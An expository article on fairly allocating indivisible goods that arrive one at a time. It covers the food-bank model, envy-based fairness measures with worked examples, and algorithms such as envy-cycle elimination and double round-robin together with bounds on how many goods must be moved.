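# Fair allocation of indivisible goods that arrive over time

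## What does it mean to stay fair while goods keep arriving?

Fair division is the study of how to share resources among recipients who value them differently. Much of the classical theory assumes that the resources can be cut anywhere, as land can, and that all of them are available before the sharing starts. The online problem for indivisible goods drops both assumptions. Each good must go whole to one recipient, and the goods arrive one at a time, so the allocator must assign each good before seeing the next.

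The standard example is a food bank that receives donations throughout the day and has to pass them on to local charities before it knows what else will come. Walsh (2014) encountered this problem while working with FoodBank Local, a start-up founded to help food banks collect and distribute donations, and turned it into a small mathematical model in *Allocation in Practice*. Later work has mostly kept the model's basic structure.

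### The model

There are n agents (the charities) and T goods (the crates of food). In round t a good arrives, the agents' values for it become visible, and an algorithm gives it to one agent. In some versions, several goods arrive in each round. An agent's bundle is the set of goods she holds at a given round. Valuations are additive, meaning that an agent's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the goods in it. An allocation is irrevocable if each good stays with the agent who first receives it, which is hard to avoid with food close to its expiry date, such as yoghurt.

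Additivity is a strong simplification. A charity in Walsh's account might want the apples or the bananas but not both. The basic model also leaves out differences in how many people the charities could feed, and so in how much they ought to get, and the requirement that all the refrigerated food go to charities on the same truck's route.

### Measuring unfairness on a small table

If two charities want the only crate, one of them gets nothing, so no allocation rule can always prevent envy. Useful definitions of fairness measure how much envy remains. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) includes a table of values small enough for readers to check each definition by hand.

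| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | Good 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 28 |
| Agent 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 29 |
| Agent 3 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 32 |

In allocation A, agent 1 gets goods 3 and 4, agent 2 gets goods 2 and 5, and agent 3 gets good 1. Agent i's envy towards agent j is i's value for j's bundle minus i's value for her own, or zero if that difference is negative. Agent 1 values her own bundle at 4, agent 2's at 9 and agent 3's at 15, so she envies agent 2 by 5 and agent 3 by 11. Agents 2 and 3 envy nobody, so the maximum envy, the largest envy between any two agents, is 11. Papers that bound maximum envy usually scale the values first so that every good is worth between 0 and 1 to everyone. Dividing the whole table by 20 does this and reduces the maximum envy to 0.55.

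An allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if any envy would disappear after hypothetically removing some single good from the envied bundle. Allocation A is EF1 because without good 5, agent 2's bundle is worth only 3 to agent 1, and without good 1, agent 3 has nothing left to envy. EFk allows up to k removals. If no good is worth more than 1, the maximum envy in an EF1 allocation is at most 1, but maximum envy of at most 1 does not imply EF1. For example, an agent with nothing who sees another agent holding ten goods worth 0.05 each has an envy of 0.5, but all ten goods must be removed to eliminate it.

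EFX, envy-freeness up to any good, is stricter. An agent's envy must disappear whichever single good we remove from the other agent's bundle, including the one she values least. (Some papers exempt goods that she values at zero.) Allocation A fails because removing good 2 from agent 2's bundle leaves good 5, which agent 1 values at 6, while she values her own bundle at 4. Swapping goods 3 and 5 between agents 1 and 2 gives allocation B, which satisfies EFX. Even when all goods are available from the start, an EFX allocation may not be guaranteed. One always exists for up to three agents with additive valuations, but Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski still listed the case of four or more as open in *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (October 2026). Without additivity, EFX allocations can fail to exist, and *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) gives a counterexample with three agents and eight goods.

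Proportionality requires each agent to receive at least 1/n of her total value for all the goods, regardless of how the other goods are divided. For agent 1, this share is a third of 28, or about 9.3, but her bundle in allocation A is worth only 4 to her. PROP1 lets her count at most one good from outside her bundle towards the share. Adding good 1 raises her value to 19, so the allocation is PROP1. PROPk allows up to k added goods. The last benchmark, the maximin share (MMS), is the most value an agent can guarantee herself by dividing all the goods into n bundles and taking the one she values least. Agent 1 does best by putting good 1 in one bundle, goods 2, 3 and 4 in another and good 5 in the third. These bundles are worth 15, 7 and 6 to her, so her maximin share is 6. The maximin shares of agents 2 and 3 are 7 and 6.

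Two more lopsided allocations, C and D, show how far apart the tests can land.

| Bundles of agents 1 / 2 / 3 | Maximum envy | Smallest k for EFk | EFX | Smallest k for PROPk | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: {3, 4} / {2, 5} / {1} | 11 | 1 | no | 1 | no |
| B: {4, 5} / {2, 3} / {1} | 7 | 1 | yes | 1 | yes |
| C: {3} / {2, 4, 5} / {1} | 13 | 2 | no | 1 | no |
| D: {2, 3, 4, 5} / nothing / {1} | 22 | 4 | no | 2 | no |

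Allocation C is PROP1 but not EF1. EF1 and MMS each imply PROP1, which is why Neoh and Teh (2026), in *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division*, treat PROP1 as a weak benchmark worth falling back on. Allocation D gives agent 2 nothing and still satisfies PROP2, because an allowance of two goods is generous when there are only five.

### Why taking turns works, and then stops working

EF1 is easy to achieve when all the goods are present. In round-robin picking, the agents take turns in a fixed order, and each takes her favourite of the remaining goods. Of any two agents, the one who picks earlier never envies the other, because she chooses before her in every cycle. The later agent may envy the earlier one, but removing the first good the earlier agent took eliminates this envy, as EF1 requires. After that first pick, the later agent always chooses before the earlier agent's next turn, so she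 does not envy the goods that remain.

In the table above, with agent 1 picking first and ties going to the lower-numbered good, agent 1 takes good 1, agent 2 good 5, agent 3 good 2, agent 1 good 3 and agent 2 good 4. Agent 3 values its own bundle at 3 and agent 1's at 23. EF1 allows envy this large as long as removing a single good from the envied bundle would eliminate it. Removing good 1 does so here, so the allocation is EF1.

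The proof requires that each agent, on her turn, can take the best of everything that remains. As Aleksandrov and Walsh (2019) point out in *Online Fair Division*, the good she wants most may not have arrived yet, or may never arrive. An online algorithm can keep only the rotation, giving each new good to the next agent whatever it is. Kahana, Segal-Halevi and Hazon (2026), in *Perpetual Fully Online Horizon-Free Approximate Fairness*, show how unfair this can be with two agents. Goods in odd rounds are worth 1 to both agents, and goods in even rounds are worth a tiny amount ε to both, so agent 1 receives every good worth 1. After 2r rounds, agent 1 holds goods worth r and agent 2 holds goods worth rε, so agent 2 envies agent 1 by r(1 − ε). Agent 2 is short of her proportional share by half that amount. Since an added good is worth at most 1, PROPk fails once the number of rounds exceeds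 4k/(1 − ε), for any k fixed in advance.

With ε = 0.01, after 100 rounds agent 1 holds goods worth 50 and agent 2 holds goods worth 0.5. Eliminating agent 2's envy would require removing 50 goods from agent 1's bundle. If all 100 goods had been available at the start, each agent could have received 25 high-value goods and 25 low-value ones, and neither would have envied the other.

A rule that took the running totals into account would avoid this problem. But *Online Fair Division with Additional Information* (2025) proves that no deterministic rule without information about the future can guarantee EF1, or even any fixed fraction of it.

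### Four choices that decide what is possible

That impossibility holds for one version of the problem. Different versions allow very different guarantees, and four choices separate them.

What fairness requires depends on when it is checked. If the food bank answers only for the final allocation, it can favour one charity in the morning and compensate the others in the afternoon. If it must be fair after every round, it cannot do this. *Online Fair Allocations with Binary Valuations and Beyond* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives an example with three agents. A rule gives the first three goods to agents 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and the allocation is EF1. The rule then gives the fourth good to agent 1, which violates EF1 because agent 3 values her own good at 6 and agent 1's bundle at 8 even without its best good. The fifth good also goes to agent 1 and raises that 8 to 12. Giving the fourth good to agent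 2 or agent 3 would have kept the allocation EF1 for that round. An irrevocable allocation that is EF1 after every round is called temporal EF1. Requiring EF1 only at the end is a weaker standard, and it is often combined with the assumption that the algorithm knows the horizon, meaning the total number of goods that will arrive.

Some goods can be moved again after they are allocated. A food bank might take back a pallet of tins from one charity and send it to another, though it could not do this with perishable food. Each such move is called an adjustment. *Achieving a Fairer Future by Changing the Past* (2019) studies how to keep the allocation EF1 at every round with as few adjustments as possible.

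Allocation algorithms differ in how much they are told about future goods. An informed algorithm is given all future goods, their values and their order in advance, while an uninformed algorithm is told nothing about them. Food banks are somewhere in between, since one day's donations tend to resemble another's. Neoh and Teh describe several kinds of partial information: each agent's total value for everything that will arrive, the list of values that will occur but not their order, or only each agent's highest value for any good that will arrive.

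The last choice is which kind of adversary to assume in the worst case. Theorists test an algorithm against an imagined adversary who picks the goods to make it fail. An adaptive adversary chooses each good after seeing who received the earlier ones, while an oblivious adversary must fix the whole sequence before the algorithm makes any random choice. If a coin toss gives the first crate to agent 1, the adaptive adversary can choose the second crate in response, but the oblivious one must choose it without knowing the result. The two are equally powerful against a deterministic algorithm, because anyone who knows the rule can work out its decisions beforehand. Donors to a food bank are not trying to make its allocation fail, so the oblivious adversary is often more realistic. The adaptive one is relevant when today's allocation can influence what arrives tomorrow.

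### The Like and Balanced Like rules

*Online Fair Division* (Aleksandrov, Aziz and colleagues, 2015) studies two rules for the hard form of Walsh's model, in which decisions are irrevocable and the future is unknown. Both rules are simple enough for a charity to use, and agents only say whether they like the good that has just arrived.

The Like rule, which Walsh had already proposed, gives each good to an agent chosen uniformly at random from those who like it. If agents report truthfully, no agent envies another in expectation. When q agents like a good, each gets it with probability 1/q, so an agent who likes it gains 1/q of its value on average, and by her own valuation no other agent gains more. This is true of every good, so it is also true of the total. It is reasonable to assume that agents are truthful because they cannot raise their expected value by misreporting.

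An allocation that is fair in expectation can still turn out very unfair. If two agents like all of m goods and value each at 1, one of them can win every toss, leaving the other with envy of m. With ten goods, the chance that one of the two takes everything is 1 in 512. The possible envy grows without bound as m grows, which in a food bank means that part of the population gets no food that night. Such runs are rare, and Neoh and Teh have since worked out what Like guarantees with high probability against an oblivious adversary.

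Among the agents who like a good, Balanced Like chooses at random from those who have received the fewest goods so far. When all values are 0 or 1, this keeps the realised envy at one unit or less. Take any two agents i and j, and consider the most recent good that j received and i also liked. Agent i was a candidate for it too, so just before that round j held no more goods than i. Agents only receive goods they like, so i valued her own bundle at the number of goods in it, and she valued j's bundle at no more than that. The new good added at most 1 to the value of j's bundle. Everything j has received since then is worthless to i, and i's own bundle can only have grown, so her envy is still at most 1. With 0/1 values, envy of at most one unit is equivalent to EF1. The argument applies after every round and for every outcome of the random draws, so the guarantee holds even against an adaptive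 adversary.

The guarantee fails when values vary more widely, because the rule counts goods and ignores their value. In an example from the 2015 paper, agent 1 values the first good at 0 and the second at p, while agent 2 values them at 1 and p − 1. Agent 2 gets the first good because only she likes it, and the second then goes to agent 1, who has fewer goods. With p = 100, agent 2 has a value of 1 and an envy of 98. This allocation still satisfies EF1, since removing the second good eliminates the envy. But if the same pair arrives again, agent 2 holds goods worth 2 to her and values agent 1's bundle at 198. Removing one good from that bundle still leaves 99, so EF1 fails.

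Balanced Like also gives agents a reason to hide what they like. Suppose three crates arrive, each worth 1 to anyone who likes it: agent 1 likes all three, agent 2 likes the first and third, and agent 3 likes only the second. If everyone is honest, agent 1 expects 9/8 crates. If she pretends not to want the first, she keeps her priority for the other two and expects 5/4. She needs to know what is coming to profit from this, and a real charity seldom does. Aleksandrov and colleagues recommend Balanced Like if the food bank can pack donations into parcels of roughly similar value to everyone, and Like otherwise.

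## Why does the standard method for adding one good reshuffle whole bundles?

An allocator who may move goods that agents already hold can guarantee EF1 after every round, even without information about the future. Lipton, Markakis and colleagues introduced the standard method, envy-cycle elimination, in *On Approximately Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2004). They wrote it for goods that are all present at the start, but it allocates them one at a time, in any order, without using information about later goods, so it works just as well when goods arrive over time.

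### The envy graph

The method tracks envy with a graph. Each agent is a node, and an arrow runs from i to j whenever i values j's bundle more than her own.

1. If some agent has no incoming arrow, nobody envies her, and she gets the new good.
2. If every agent has an incoming arrow, the graph contains a cycle. To find one, start at any agent, step back to someone who envies her, then to someone who envies that person, and so on. There are only n agents, so the walk must eventually come back to an agent it has already visited.
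3. Rotate the bundles around the cycle, so that each agent in it takes the whole bundle of the agent she envies. Redraw the graph and return to step 1.

All versions of the method keep the allocation EF1, but they differ in when they rotate bundles. Lipton and colleagues clear every cycle before allocating the next good, while the version in the survey by Amanatidis and colleagues rotates only when every agent is envied. For this reason, *Envy Cycle Elimination with Strategic Agents* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and Reiffenhäuser, 2026) describes the method as a family of algorithms.

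The proof shows that, after every step, each agent values her own bundle at least as much as any non-empty bundle without the good added to it last. Suppose this property holds and an unenvied agent p receives good g. Before g arrived, everyone valued her own bundle at least as much as p's, so the property holds for p's larger bundle, with g as the good to remove. The other bundles have not changed, and p's value for her own bundle has not fallen, so the property holds for them too. A rotation does not change what is in any bundle. Agents in the cycle get bundles they value more, and everyone else keeps hers, so the property still holds. It is slightly stronger than EF1, because removing the same good from a bundle satisfies every agent.

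Lipton and colleagues also prove that the rotations must end, by counting arrows. Arrows between agents outside the cycle do not change. An outsider who envied the holder of a bundle in the cycle now envies its new holder, so the number of these arrows stays the same. The agents in the cycle are better off, so they envy no more outsiders than before, and each envies at least one fewer bundle within the cycle because she now holds one she used to envy. Every rotation therefore removes at least one arrow. A new good adds at most n − 1 arrows, all pointing at its recipient, so T goods cause fewer than nT rotations. Finding and rotating a cycle takes on the order of n² steps, which gives a running time of order Tn³. Hsu (2025), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, instead proves termination by showing that the sum of all envies falls with each rotation.

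Neither argument adds up the values of separate goods. The proof needs only monotone valuations, meaning that an extra good never makes a bundle worth less. This covers the charity that wants apples or bananas but not both, which the additive model leaves out. Round-robin picking can fail when valuations are not additive. Hsu gives an example with six goods, in which agent 1 values a bundle at the number of goods in it. Agent 2 does the same, except that any bundle with at least two of goods 1, 3 and 5 is worth 10 to her. Each good on its own is worth 1 to both agents, so if they take turns and break ties by picking the lowest number, agent 1 gets goods 1, 3 and 5. Agent 2 values her own bundle at 3 and agent 1's at 10, even after any one good is removed from agent 1's. If the goods instead arrive in numerical order and ties go to agent 1, envy-cycle elimination swaps the two bundles after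 good 5. Agent 2 ends up with goods 1 and 3, and neither agent envies the other.

Lipton and colleagues stated their guarantee as a bound on maximum envy, and Budish did not formally define EF1 until 2011. Their bound is α, the most that any one good can add to any agent's value for any bundle. The best earlier bound, for additive valuations, was of order αn^(3/2). No general bound below α is possible, because when the only good is worth α to each of two agents, the one who does not receive it has envy of α.

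However, the method relies on monotonicity, so it can fail for chores, which agents would rather not receive. For chores, EF1 lets us remove a chore from the envious agent's own bundle. A rotation gives her a bundle she prefers, but that bundle may consist of many small chores, and removing one of them may not eliminate her envy. Hsu describes a repair by Bhaskar and colleagues that restricts which cycles the method may rotate.

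### From one swap to thousands of moves

Two goods are enough to cause a rotation. Good 1 is worth 4 to both agents and goes to agent 1. Agent 2 now envies agent 1, so good 2, worth 6 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, has to go to agent 2. Each agent then envies the other, because agent 1 values her own bundle at 4 and the other at 6, while agent 2 values hers at 1 and the other at 4. The method swaps the bundles, so both goods change hands and neither agent envies the other.

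The allocation was already EF1 before the swap, since each bundle held a single good. The swap protects the next round. Suppose the agents keep what they have and a third good arrives that is worth 5 to both. If agent 1 gets it, agent 2 values her own bundle at 1 and agent 1's at 4 even after the new good is removed. If agent 2 gets it, agent 1 values her own bundle at 4 and agent 2's at 5 even after good 2 is removed. EF1 fails either way, so at least one earlier good has to move.

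The number of adjustments in a swap depends on when it happens. *Achieving a Fairer Future by Changing the Past* compares the allocations at the ends of successive rounds and does not count the good that has just arrived. If the swap happens in round 2, only good 1 counts as an adjustment, but if it happens when good 3 arrives, goods 1 and 2 both count.

Reshuffling moves more goods as the bundles grow. As the example continues, the goods in odd rounds are worth 8 to both agents, and the goods in even rounds are worth 12 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2. When neither agent envies the other, agent 1 gets the new good.

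| Round | Value to agents 1 / 2 | New good first goes to | Bundles of agents 1 / 2 at the end | Earlier goods moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 4 | agent 1 | {1} / nothing | 0 |
| 2 | 6 / 1 | agent 2 | {2} / {1} | 1 |
| 3 | 8 / 8 | agent 1 | {2, 3} / {1} | 0 |
| 4 | 12 / 2 | agent 2 | {1, 4} / {2, 3} | 3 |
| 5 | 8 / 8 | agent 1 | {1, 4, 5} / {2, 3} | 0 |
| 6 | 12 / 2 | agent 2 | {2, 3, 6} / {1, 4, 5} | 5 |

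In every even round, agent 1 comes to envy agent 2 by 2, agent 2 envies agent 1 by 3, and the agents swap their entire bundles. The swaps move 1 earlier good in round 2, 3 in round 4, 5 in round 6 and so on, for a total of T²/4 adjustments after an even number of rounds T. After 100 rounds there have been 2,500 adjustments, and good 1 alone has changed hands 50 times. Moving every earlier good in every round would take 4,950 adjustments, so the method only saves about half of them.

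None of these moves were necessary. Giving every odd-numbered good to agent 2 and every even-numbered good to agent 1 keeps the allocation EF1 after every round without any moves. Choosing this allocation requires knowing in advance which goods will arrive. With two agents, that knowledge is always enough to avoid moves, and even without it they never need more than T moves.

### Permanent piles, provisional owners

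Envy-cycle elimination adds one good at a time to the current allocation and requires no information about later goods. However, every bundle can move to a different agent from one round to the next.

Bundles of goods only grow. Amanatidis, Birmpas and Reiffenhäuser observe that each non-empty bundle at any moment ends up inside exactly one final bundle, so goods that are once together stay together. A rotation changes only which agent owns each bundle. If the food bank kept all n bundles in its warehouse until the end of the day, it would only have to change the labels, but if the charities have already collected their food, every crate in the cycle has to be moved to another charity.

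A smaller repair is sometimes available. In the example with a third good worth 5, if the agents have not yet swapped, moving good 2 to agent 1 and giving good 3 to agent 2 removes all envy with one adjustment, whereas the delayed swap needs two. But a partial move changes the contents of the bundles, so one must check whether agents who did not envy the old bundles envy the new ones. Rotating whole bundles makes this check unnecessary because their contents stay the same. It also never leaves anyone with a bundle she values less than the one she had.

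An allocator also can't always get from one fair allocation to another in small steps. In *Reconfiguration in Fair Division Revisited*, Frank and Suksompong (2026) consider sequences of one-for-one exchanges that keep the allocation EFk throughout. For every fixed k, they find two EF1 allocations with the same bundle sizes that no such sequence connects, even when envy-cycle elimination produced both. The result is about pairs of possible outcomes, and does not show that any particular rotation is impossible to carry out gradually. If round-robin picking produced both allocations instead, and their bundle sizes match, there is always a sequence that stays EF2.

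### When everyone has the same values

If all agents share one valuation v, a cycle of envy is impossible. An arrow from i to j means that v is lower for i's bundle than for j's, so following the arrows around a cycle would lead to a bundle worth more than itself. No one envies the agent with the least valuable bundle, so giving each new good to whoever has that bundle at the time keeps the allocation EF1 after every round without moving any earlier goods. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) also proves this directly. The argument still works if the agents' valuations differ only in scale. If one charity's values are all exactly double another's, they still agree on which of two bundles is better.

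For additive valuations, this is close to Graham's old scheduling rule, which sorts jobs from longest to shortest and gives each to the machine with the least work so far. Lipton and colleagues point out the connection, with agents as machines and goods as jobs. Goods that arrive over time cannot be sorted, which can make the allocation less even. Suppose three goods arrive in order, worth 1, 1 and 2 to each of two agents. The poorest-first rule produces bundles worth 3 and 1, while sorting first would have given 2 and 2. The unsorted allocation is EF1 but not EFX, since removing a good worth 1 from the larger bundle leaves 2, which is still more than the other bundle's 1.

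The reshuffling happens because agents value the goods differently. In a two-agent swap, each agent prefers the other's bundle, so both gain.

### Choosing among the unenvied

The method leaves open which agent gets the next good when several are unenvied and, if all the goods are present, which good to allocate next. Celine and Suksompong (2026), in *Optimizing the Envy Cycle Elimination Algorithm*, study whether better choices lead to higher welfare, measured either as the sum of the agents' values or as the value of the worst-off agent. They assume additive valuations, scaled so that all the goods together are worth 1 to each agent. For each way of choosing, they compute the worst-case ratio between the best possible welfare and the welfare the method may produce.

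When the method's choices are arbitrary, the ratio for the sum is n². The best possible sum is at most n, and the method can end with a sum as low as 1/n. The sum cannot go lower because, without envy cycles, at least one agent envies nobody and so holds at least 1/n of her total value. The ratio for the worst-off agent is infinite.

The case closest to arriving goods is when the order is fixed and only the recipient can be chosen. The natural rule is to pick the unenvied agent who values the new good most, but Celine and Suksompong prove that this does not improve either ratio in the worst case. In their example, a good worth nearly everything to agent 1 arrives while another agent envies her, so it must go to someone who places no value on it.

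Choosing the goods but not the agents lowers the ratio for the sum only slightly, to n² − n + 1. Choosing both together helps much more, even if only in the first round, by starting with the agent-good pair that has the highest value. For ten agents, the ratio falls from 100 to 12. But a food bank with only one crate to allocate has no choice of goods, so it cannot use this improvement.

The simple rule does better on average. Celine and Suksompong generated 10,000 random instances for each combination of two or three agents and up to nine goods, and also used 3,619 real instances from Spliddit, a fair division website. In almost every case with more goods than agents, picking the agent with the highest value for the good clearly beat arbitrary choices on both measures. The rule is therefore a sensible default for arriving goods if the agents report their values honestly.

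Agents may not report their values truthfully, because an agent who claims to envy someone can stop that person from receiving the next good. Amanatidis, Birmpas and Reiffenhäuser give an example with two goods, where both agents value only good 2. If both are honest and ties go to agent 1, she gets both goods. If agent 2 pretends to want good 1, she appears to envy agent 1 and gets good 2 instead. An agent who reports truthfully always sees the result as EF1. But with four or more agents, every variant they study has cases where nobody can gain by changing her report and the allocation is not EF1, or even any fixed fraction of it, by one agent's true values.

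Celine and Suksompong add a final round of rotations after the last good, which EF1 does not require. Their ratios measure welfare but not how many goods change hands, and raising welfare can mean moving more goods. Suppose each of n agents wants exactly one of n goods, and the method gives every agent a good that only her neighbour wants. The last good completes a cycle, and rotating it gives everyone the good she wants but takes n − 1 adjustments. Waiting for the next arrival before rotating postpones those adjustments, but until then nobody holds anything she values.

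## How few earlier goods must be moved to keep envy within one good at every round?

In the six-round example, envy-cycle elimination made nine adjustments where an allocator who knew the sequence would have made none. Methods that move individual goods instead of whole bundles need far fewer adjustments, even without information about the future.

*Achieving a Fairer Future by Changing the Past* measures the total number of adjustments over all T rounds, counting each moved good once regardless of its size. An allocator who rebuilds the whole allocation every round makes at most 0 + 1 + … + (T − 1) = T(T − 1)/2 adjustments, so a method is only useful if its total grows more slowly than T².

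### Two agents and one split good

Zeng (2018), in *Dynamic Fair Division with Indivisible Items*, solved the two-agent case with a method now known as fractional item rounding. Alongside the real allocation, the algorithm keeps an imaginary one in which goods are divisible, and an agent who holds half of a good gets half its value. The imaginary allocation is always proportional, meaning that each agent values her share at at least half of the total, so neither envies the other. Each round has three steps.

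1. Split the new good in half. Both agents gain half of what it is worth to them, so the imaginary allocation stays proportional.
2. If an earlier good is also split, let the agents trade fractions of the two goods until one of the goods is whole.
3. In the real allocation, give the good that is still split to the agent with the larger fraction, or to agent 1 if the fractions are equal.

The trade in step 2 never hurts either agent. If the agents disagree about how much one good is worth in terms of the other, some exchange rate between their two valuations benefits both. If they agree, they trade at that rate and neither gains or loses. They continue until one of them runs out of the good they are giving, which then belongs entirely to the other agent.

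In the six-round example, good 1 is worth 4 to both agents, and good 2 is worth 6 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2. In round 2, agent 1 trades 7/16 of good 1 for agent 2's half of good 2, and each gains 1.25. Agent 1 keeps 1/16 of good 1, so the method gives all of good 1 to agent 2. The table shows the method applied to all six goods, assuming that the agents gain equally from a trade when both can gain, and otherwise make the smallest trade that leaves one good whole.

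| Round | Good still split | Agent 1's fraction of it | Real bundles of agents 1 / 2 | Earlier goods moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | {1} / nothing | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/16 | {2} / {1} | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 17/32 | {2, 3} / {1} | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3/32 | {2, 4} / {1, 3} | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 19/32 | {2, 4, 5} / {1, 3} | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 5/32 | {2, 4, 6} / {1, 3, 5} | 1 |

The real allocation is EF1. Suppose agent 1 gets the split good g. Neither agent envied the other in the imaginary allocation, and the rounding only helps agent 1, so she still does not envy agent 2. In the imaginary allocation, agent 2 held at most half of g and agent 1 at least half. If g is removed from both bundles, agent 2 therefore loses no more than agent 1 does, by agent 2's values. So agent 2 values the goods she holds in full at least as much as agent 1's other goods, and removing g eliminates any envy she has.

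Trades involve only split goods, so a good never changes hands once it is whole. In each round, the only earlier good that can move is the one still split at the end of the previous round. The first round therefore needs no adjustments and each later round needs at most one, for a total of at most T − 1 over T rounds. In the example, 100 rounds require at most 99 adjustments, compared with 2,500 under envy-cycle elimination.

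Part of the method extends to any number of agents. In a graph with a line from each agent to every good she holds all or part of, the agents on any loop can pass fractions around until one line disappears. A system of linear equations determines the amounts. Either it has a solution in which every agent on the loop gains equally, or some transfer changes nobody's value. With n agents and T goods, a graph without loops has at most n + T − 1 lines. Every good has at least one line, so at most n − 1 goods stay split. A food bank that could divide n − 1 crates, and change how it divides them, could therefore keep the allocation proportional after every round without ever moving a whole crate. But the rounding step does not extend in the same way, because the proof of EF1 needs an imaginary allocation without envy, and a proportional allocation can still contain envy when there are three or more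 agents.

### Forcing a move in every block of six goods

Without information about the future, no deterministic method for two agents can do much better than one move per round. Zeng proves this with an adversary who sends goods in blocks of six. The unit of value is 1 in the first block and is multiplied by 14 in each later block. The first, third and fifth goods of a block are worth one unit to both agents. After seeing who received each of these, the adversary sends a good that this agent values at one unit and the other agent values at a quarter of a unit.

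Suppose the allocator moves nothing during the first block. No good is worth more than 1, so EF1 limits envy to 1. Say good 1 goes to agent 1. Good 2 is worth 1/4 to agent 2, and she must get it, because otherwise her envy would be 5/4. She still envies agent 1 by 3/4, so she must get good 3 too. This raises agent 1's envy to 1, so agent 1 must get good 4, which is worth 1/4 to her. Each agent now envies the other by 3/4. Good 5 is worth 1 to both, so whoever doesn't get it will envy the other by 7/4. This violates EF1, so the allocator has to move an earlier good.

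An agent might start a later block with a surplus, valuing her own bundle above the other agent's, and this could absorb some of the envy. The growth in values keeps any surplus below a quarter of a unit. If a surplus counts as negative envy, goods that both agents value equally cancel out in the sum of their envies. Each earlier block contains three goods that the agents value differently, and each of these goods lowers the sum by at most three quarters of that block's unit. Over all earlier blocks, they lower it by less than 9/52 of the current unit. EF1 also limits each agent's envy at the start of the block to the largest value so far, which is 1/14 of the current unit. The other agent's surplus is therefore less than 9/52 + 1/14 = 89/364, just under 1/4. If values grew by a factor of 13, this bound would be more than 1/4.

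A surplus below a quarter of a unit does not change any step of the argument for the first block. Every complete block therefore forces at least one move, for a total of at least ⌊T/6⌋. For 100 goods, the best deterministic guarantee is between 16 and 99 moves. The adversary needs extreme values to force 16 moves, since the goods in the sixteenth block are worth about 10¹⁷ times as much as those in the first. A food bank's donations do not grow in value like that, so it may need fewer moves.

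### Two piles with opposite picking orders

With three or more agents, the allocator could rerun round-robin picking on all the goods after every arrival. The resulting allocation is always EF1, but a single new good can change everyone's later picks, and the total number of moves over T rounds can reach T(T − 1)/2.

*Achieving a Fairer Future by Changing the Past* reduces the total with double round-robin, a method that keeps the goods in two piles. New goods go into a small side pile, which the allocator empties into the main pile every √T rounds (assuming T is a perfect square). After every arrival, the agents pick from the main pile in the order 1, 2, …, n and from the side pile in the reverse order. An agent's bundle is everything she picks from both piles.

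The opposite orders make the combined allocation EF1. Suppose agent i is ahead of agent j in the main pile. Then i does not envy j's picks from that pile. In the side pile j picks before i, but removing j's first pick there eliminates i's envy. Removing that one good therefore also eliminates i's envy towards j over the two piles combined. The same argument works for j's envy towards i, with the piles exchanged. If both piles used the same order, the agent behind could envy the other in both, and the proof would require removing two goods.

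The main pile changes √T times and never holds more than T goods, so it causes at most T^(3/2) adjustments. The side pile can change in every round but never holds more than √T goods, so it also causes at most T^(3/2). The total number of adjustments is therefore at most 2T^(3/2).

For T = 16, this gives 128 adjustments, more than the 120 that rebuilding everything could take. A closer count, which leaves out new goods and uses each pile's actual size, lowers the maximum to T(√T − 1), or 48 for 16 goods.

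A demanding test case has three agents who each prefer every new good to all the earlier ones. After round 3, the side pile contains goods 1, 2 and 3. Agent 3 picks first and takes good 3, agent 2 takes good 2, and agent 1 takes good 1. In round 4, all four goods enter the main pile. Agent 1 picks first and takes good 4, agent 2 takes good 3, agent 3 takes good 2, and agent 1 takes good 1. Goods 2 and 3 have changed owners. The following table gives the rest of the run.

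| Rounds | Moves within the side pile | Moves when the side pile is emptied | Total | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 5–8 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 9–12 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 13–16 | 3 | 14 | 17 | 18 |
| All | 12 | 32 | 44 | 48 |

Rerunning ordinary round-robin after every arrival would have moved every earlier good each time, for a total of 120 moves. But both methods use only the agents' rankings. If the three agents also agreed on the values, the poorest-first rule would need no moves.

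Choosing √T requires knowing the horizon, but the method uses no other information about the future. Emptying the side pile in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on removes this requirement and keeps the total at order T^(3/2). A third, intermediate pile could lower the total to order T^(4/3), but the proof of EF1 would no longer hold. Any two agents would pick in the same relative order in at least two of the three piles, and the one who picks later could envy the other in both, so the argument would guarantee only EF2.

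### The gap between T and T^(3/2)

With two agents, an algorithm that knows the whole sequence of goods needs no adjustments. With three or more, *Achieving a Fairer Future by Changing the Past* proves that even such an informed algorithm needs a number of adjustments proportional to the number of goods, T, in the worst case. For uninformed algorithms, the best general upper bound is still of order T^(3/2), which is 100 times T when T is 10,000.

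The paper conjectures that order T moves are enough even without information about the future, and proves this when the number of agents is fixed and their values for goods come from a fixed, finite set. Aleksandrov and Walsh list as an open question whether informed algorithms need only order T moves while uninformed ones need T^(3/2). Zeng mentions that some methods also achieve a linear total for a fixed number of agents, using n² moves per round. These methods keep maximum envy within the order of n√(log n) for goods worth at most 1, which is a weaker guarantee than EF1.

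*Fairly Allocating (Contiguous) Dynamic Indivisible Items with Few Adjustments* (Yang, 2022) shows that if no agent assigns more than m different values to the goods, order mT adjustments are enough, regardless of the number of agents n. The previous bound of this kind was of order nmT.

Yang's algorithm arranges the goods in layers, with one good per agent in each full layer. Every agent likes her good in each layer at least as much as any good in the next layer. A new good starts in the top layer. If an agent prefers it to the good she holds in that layer, she swaps, and the algorithm offers her old good to the others in the layer. Once nobody wants the leftover good, it moves down to the next layer. In the last layer, it goes to an agent who does not yet have a good there.

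The allocation is EF1 because, if we remove agent j's good in the top layer, we can match each of her other goods with agent i's good in the layer above, which i likes at least as much. Every swap strictly raises an agent's value for the good she holds in a layer. With m possible values, this happens fewer than m times for each agent in each layer. There are about T/n layers with n agents in each, so the total number of swaps is of order mT.

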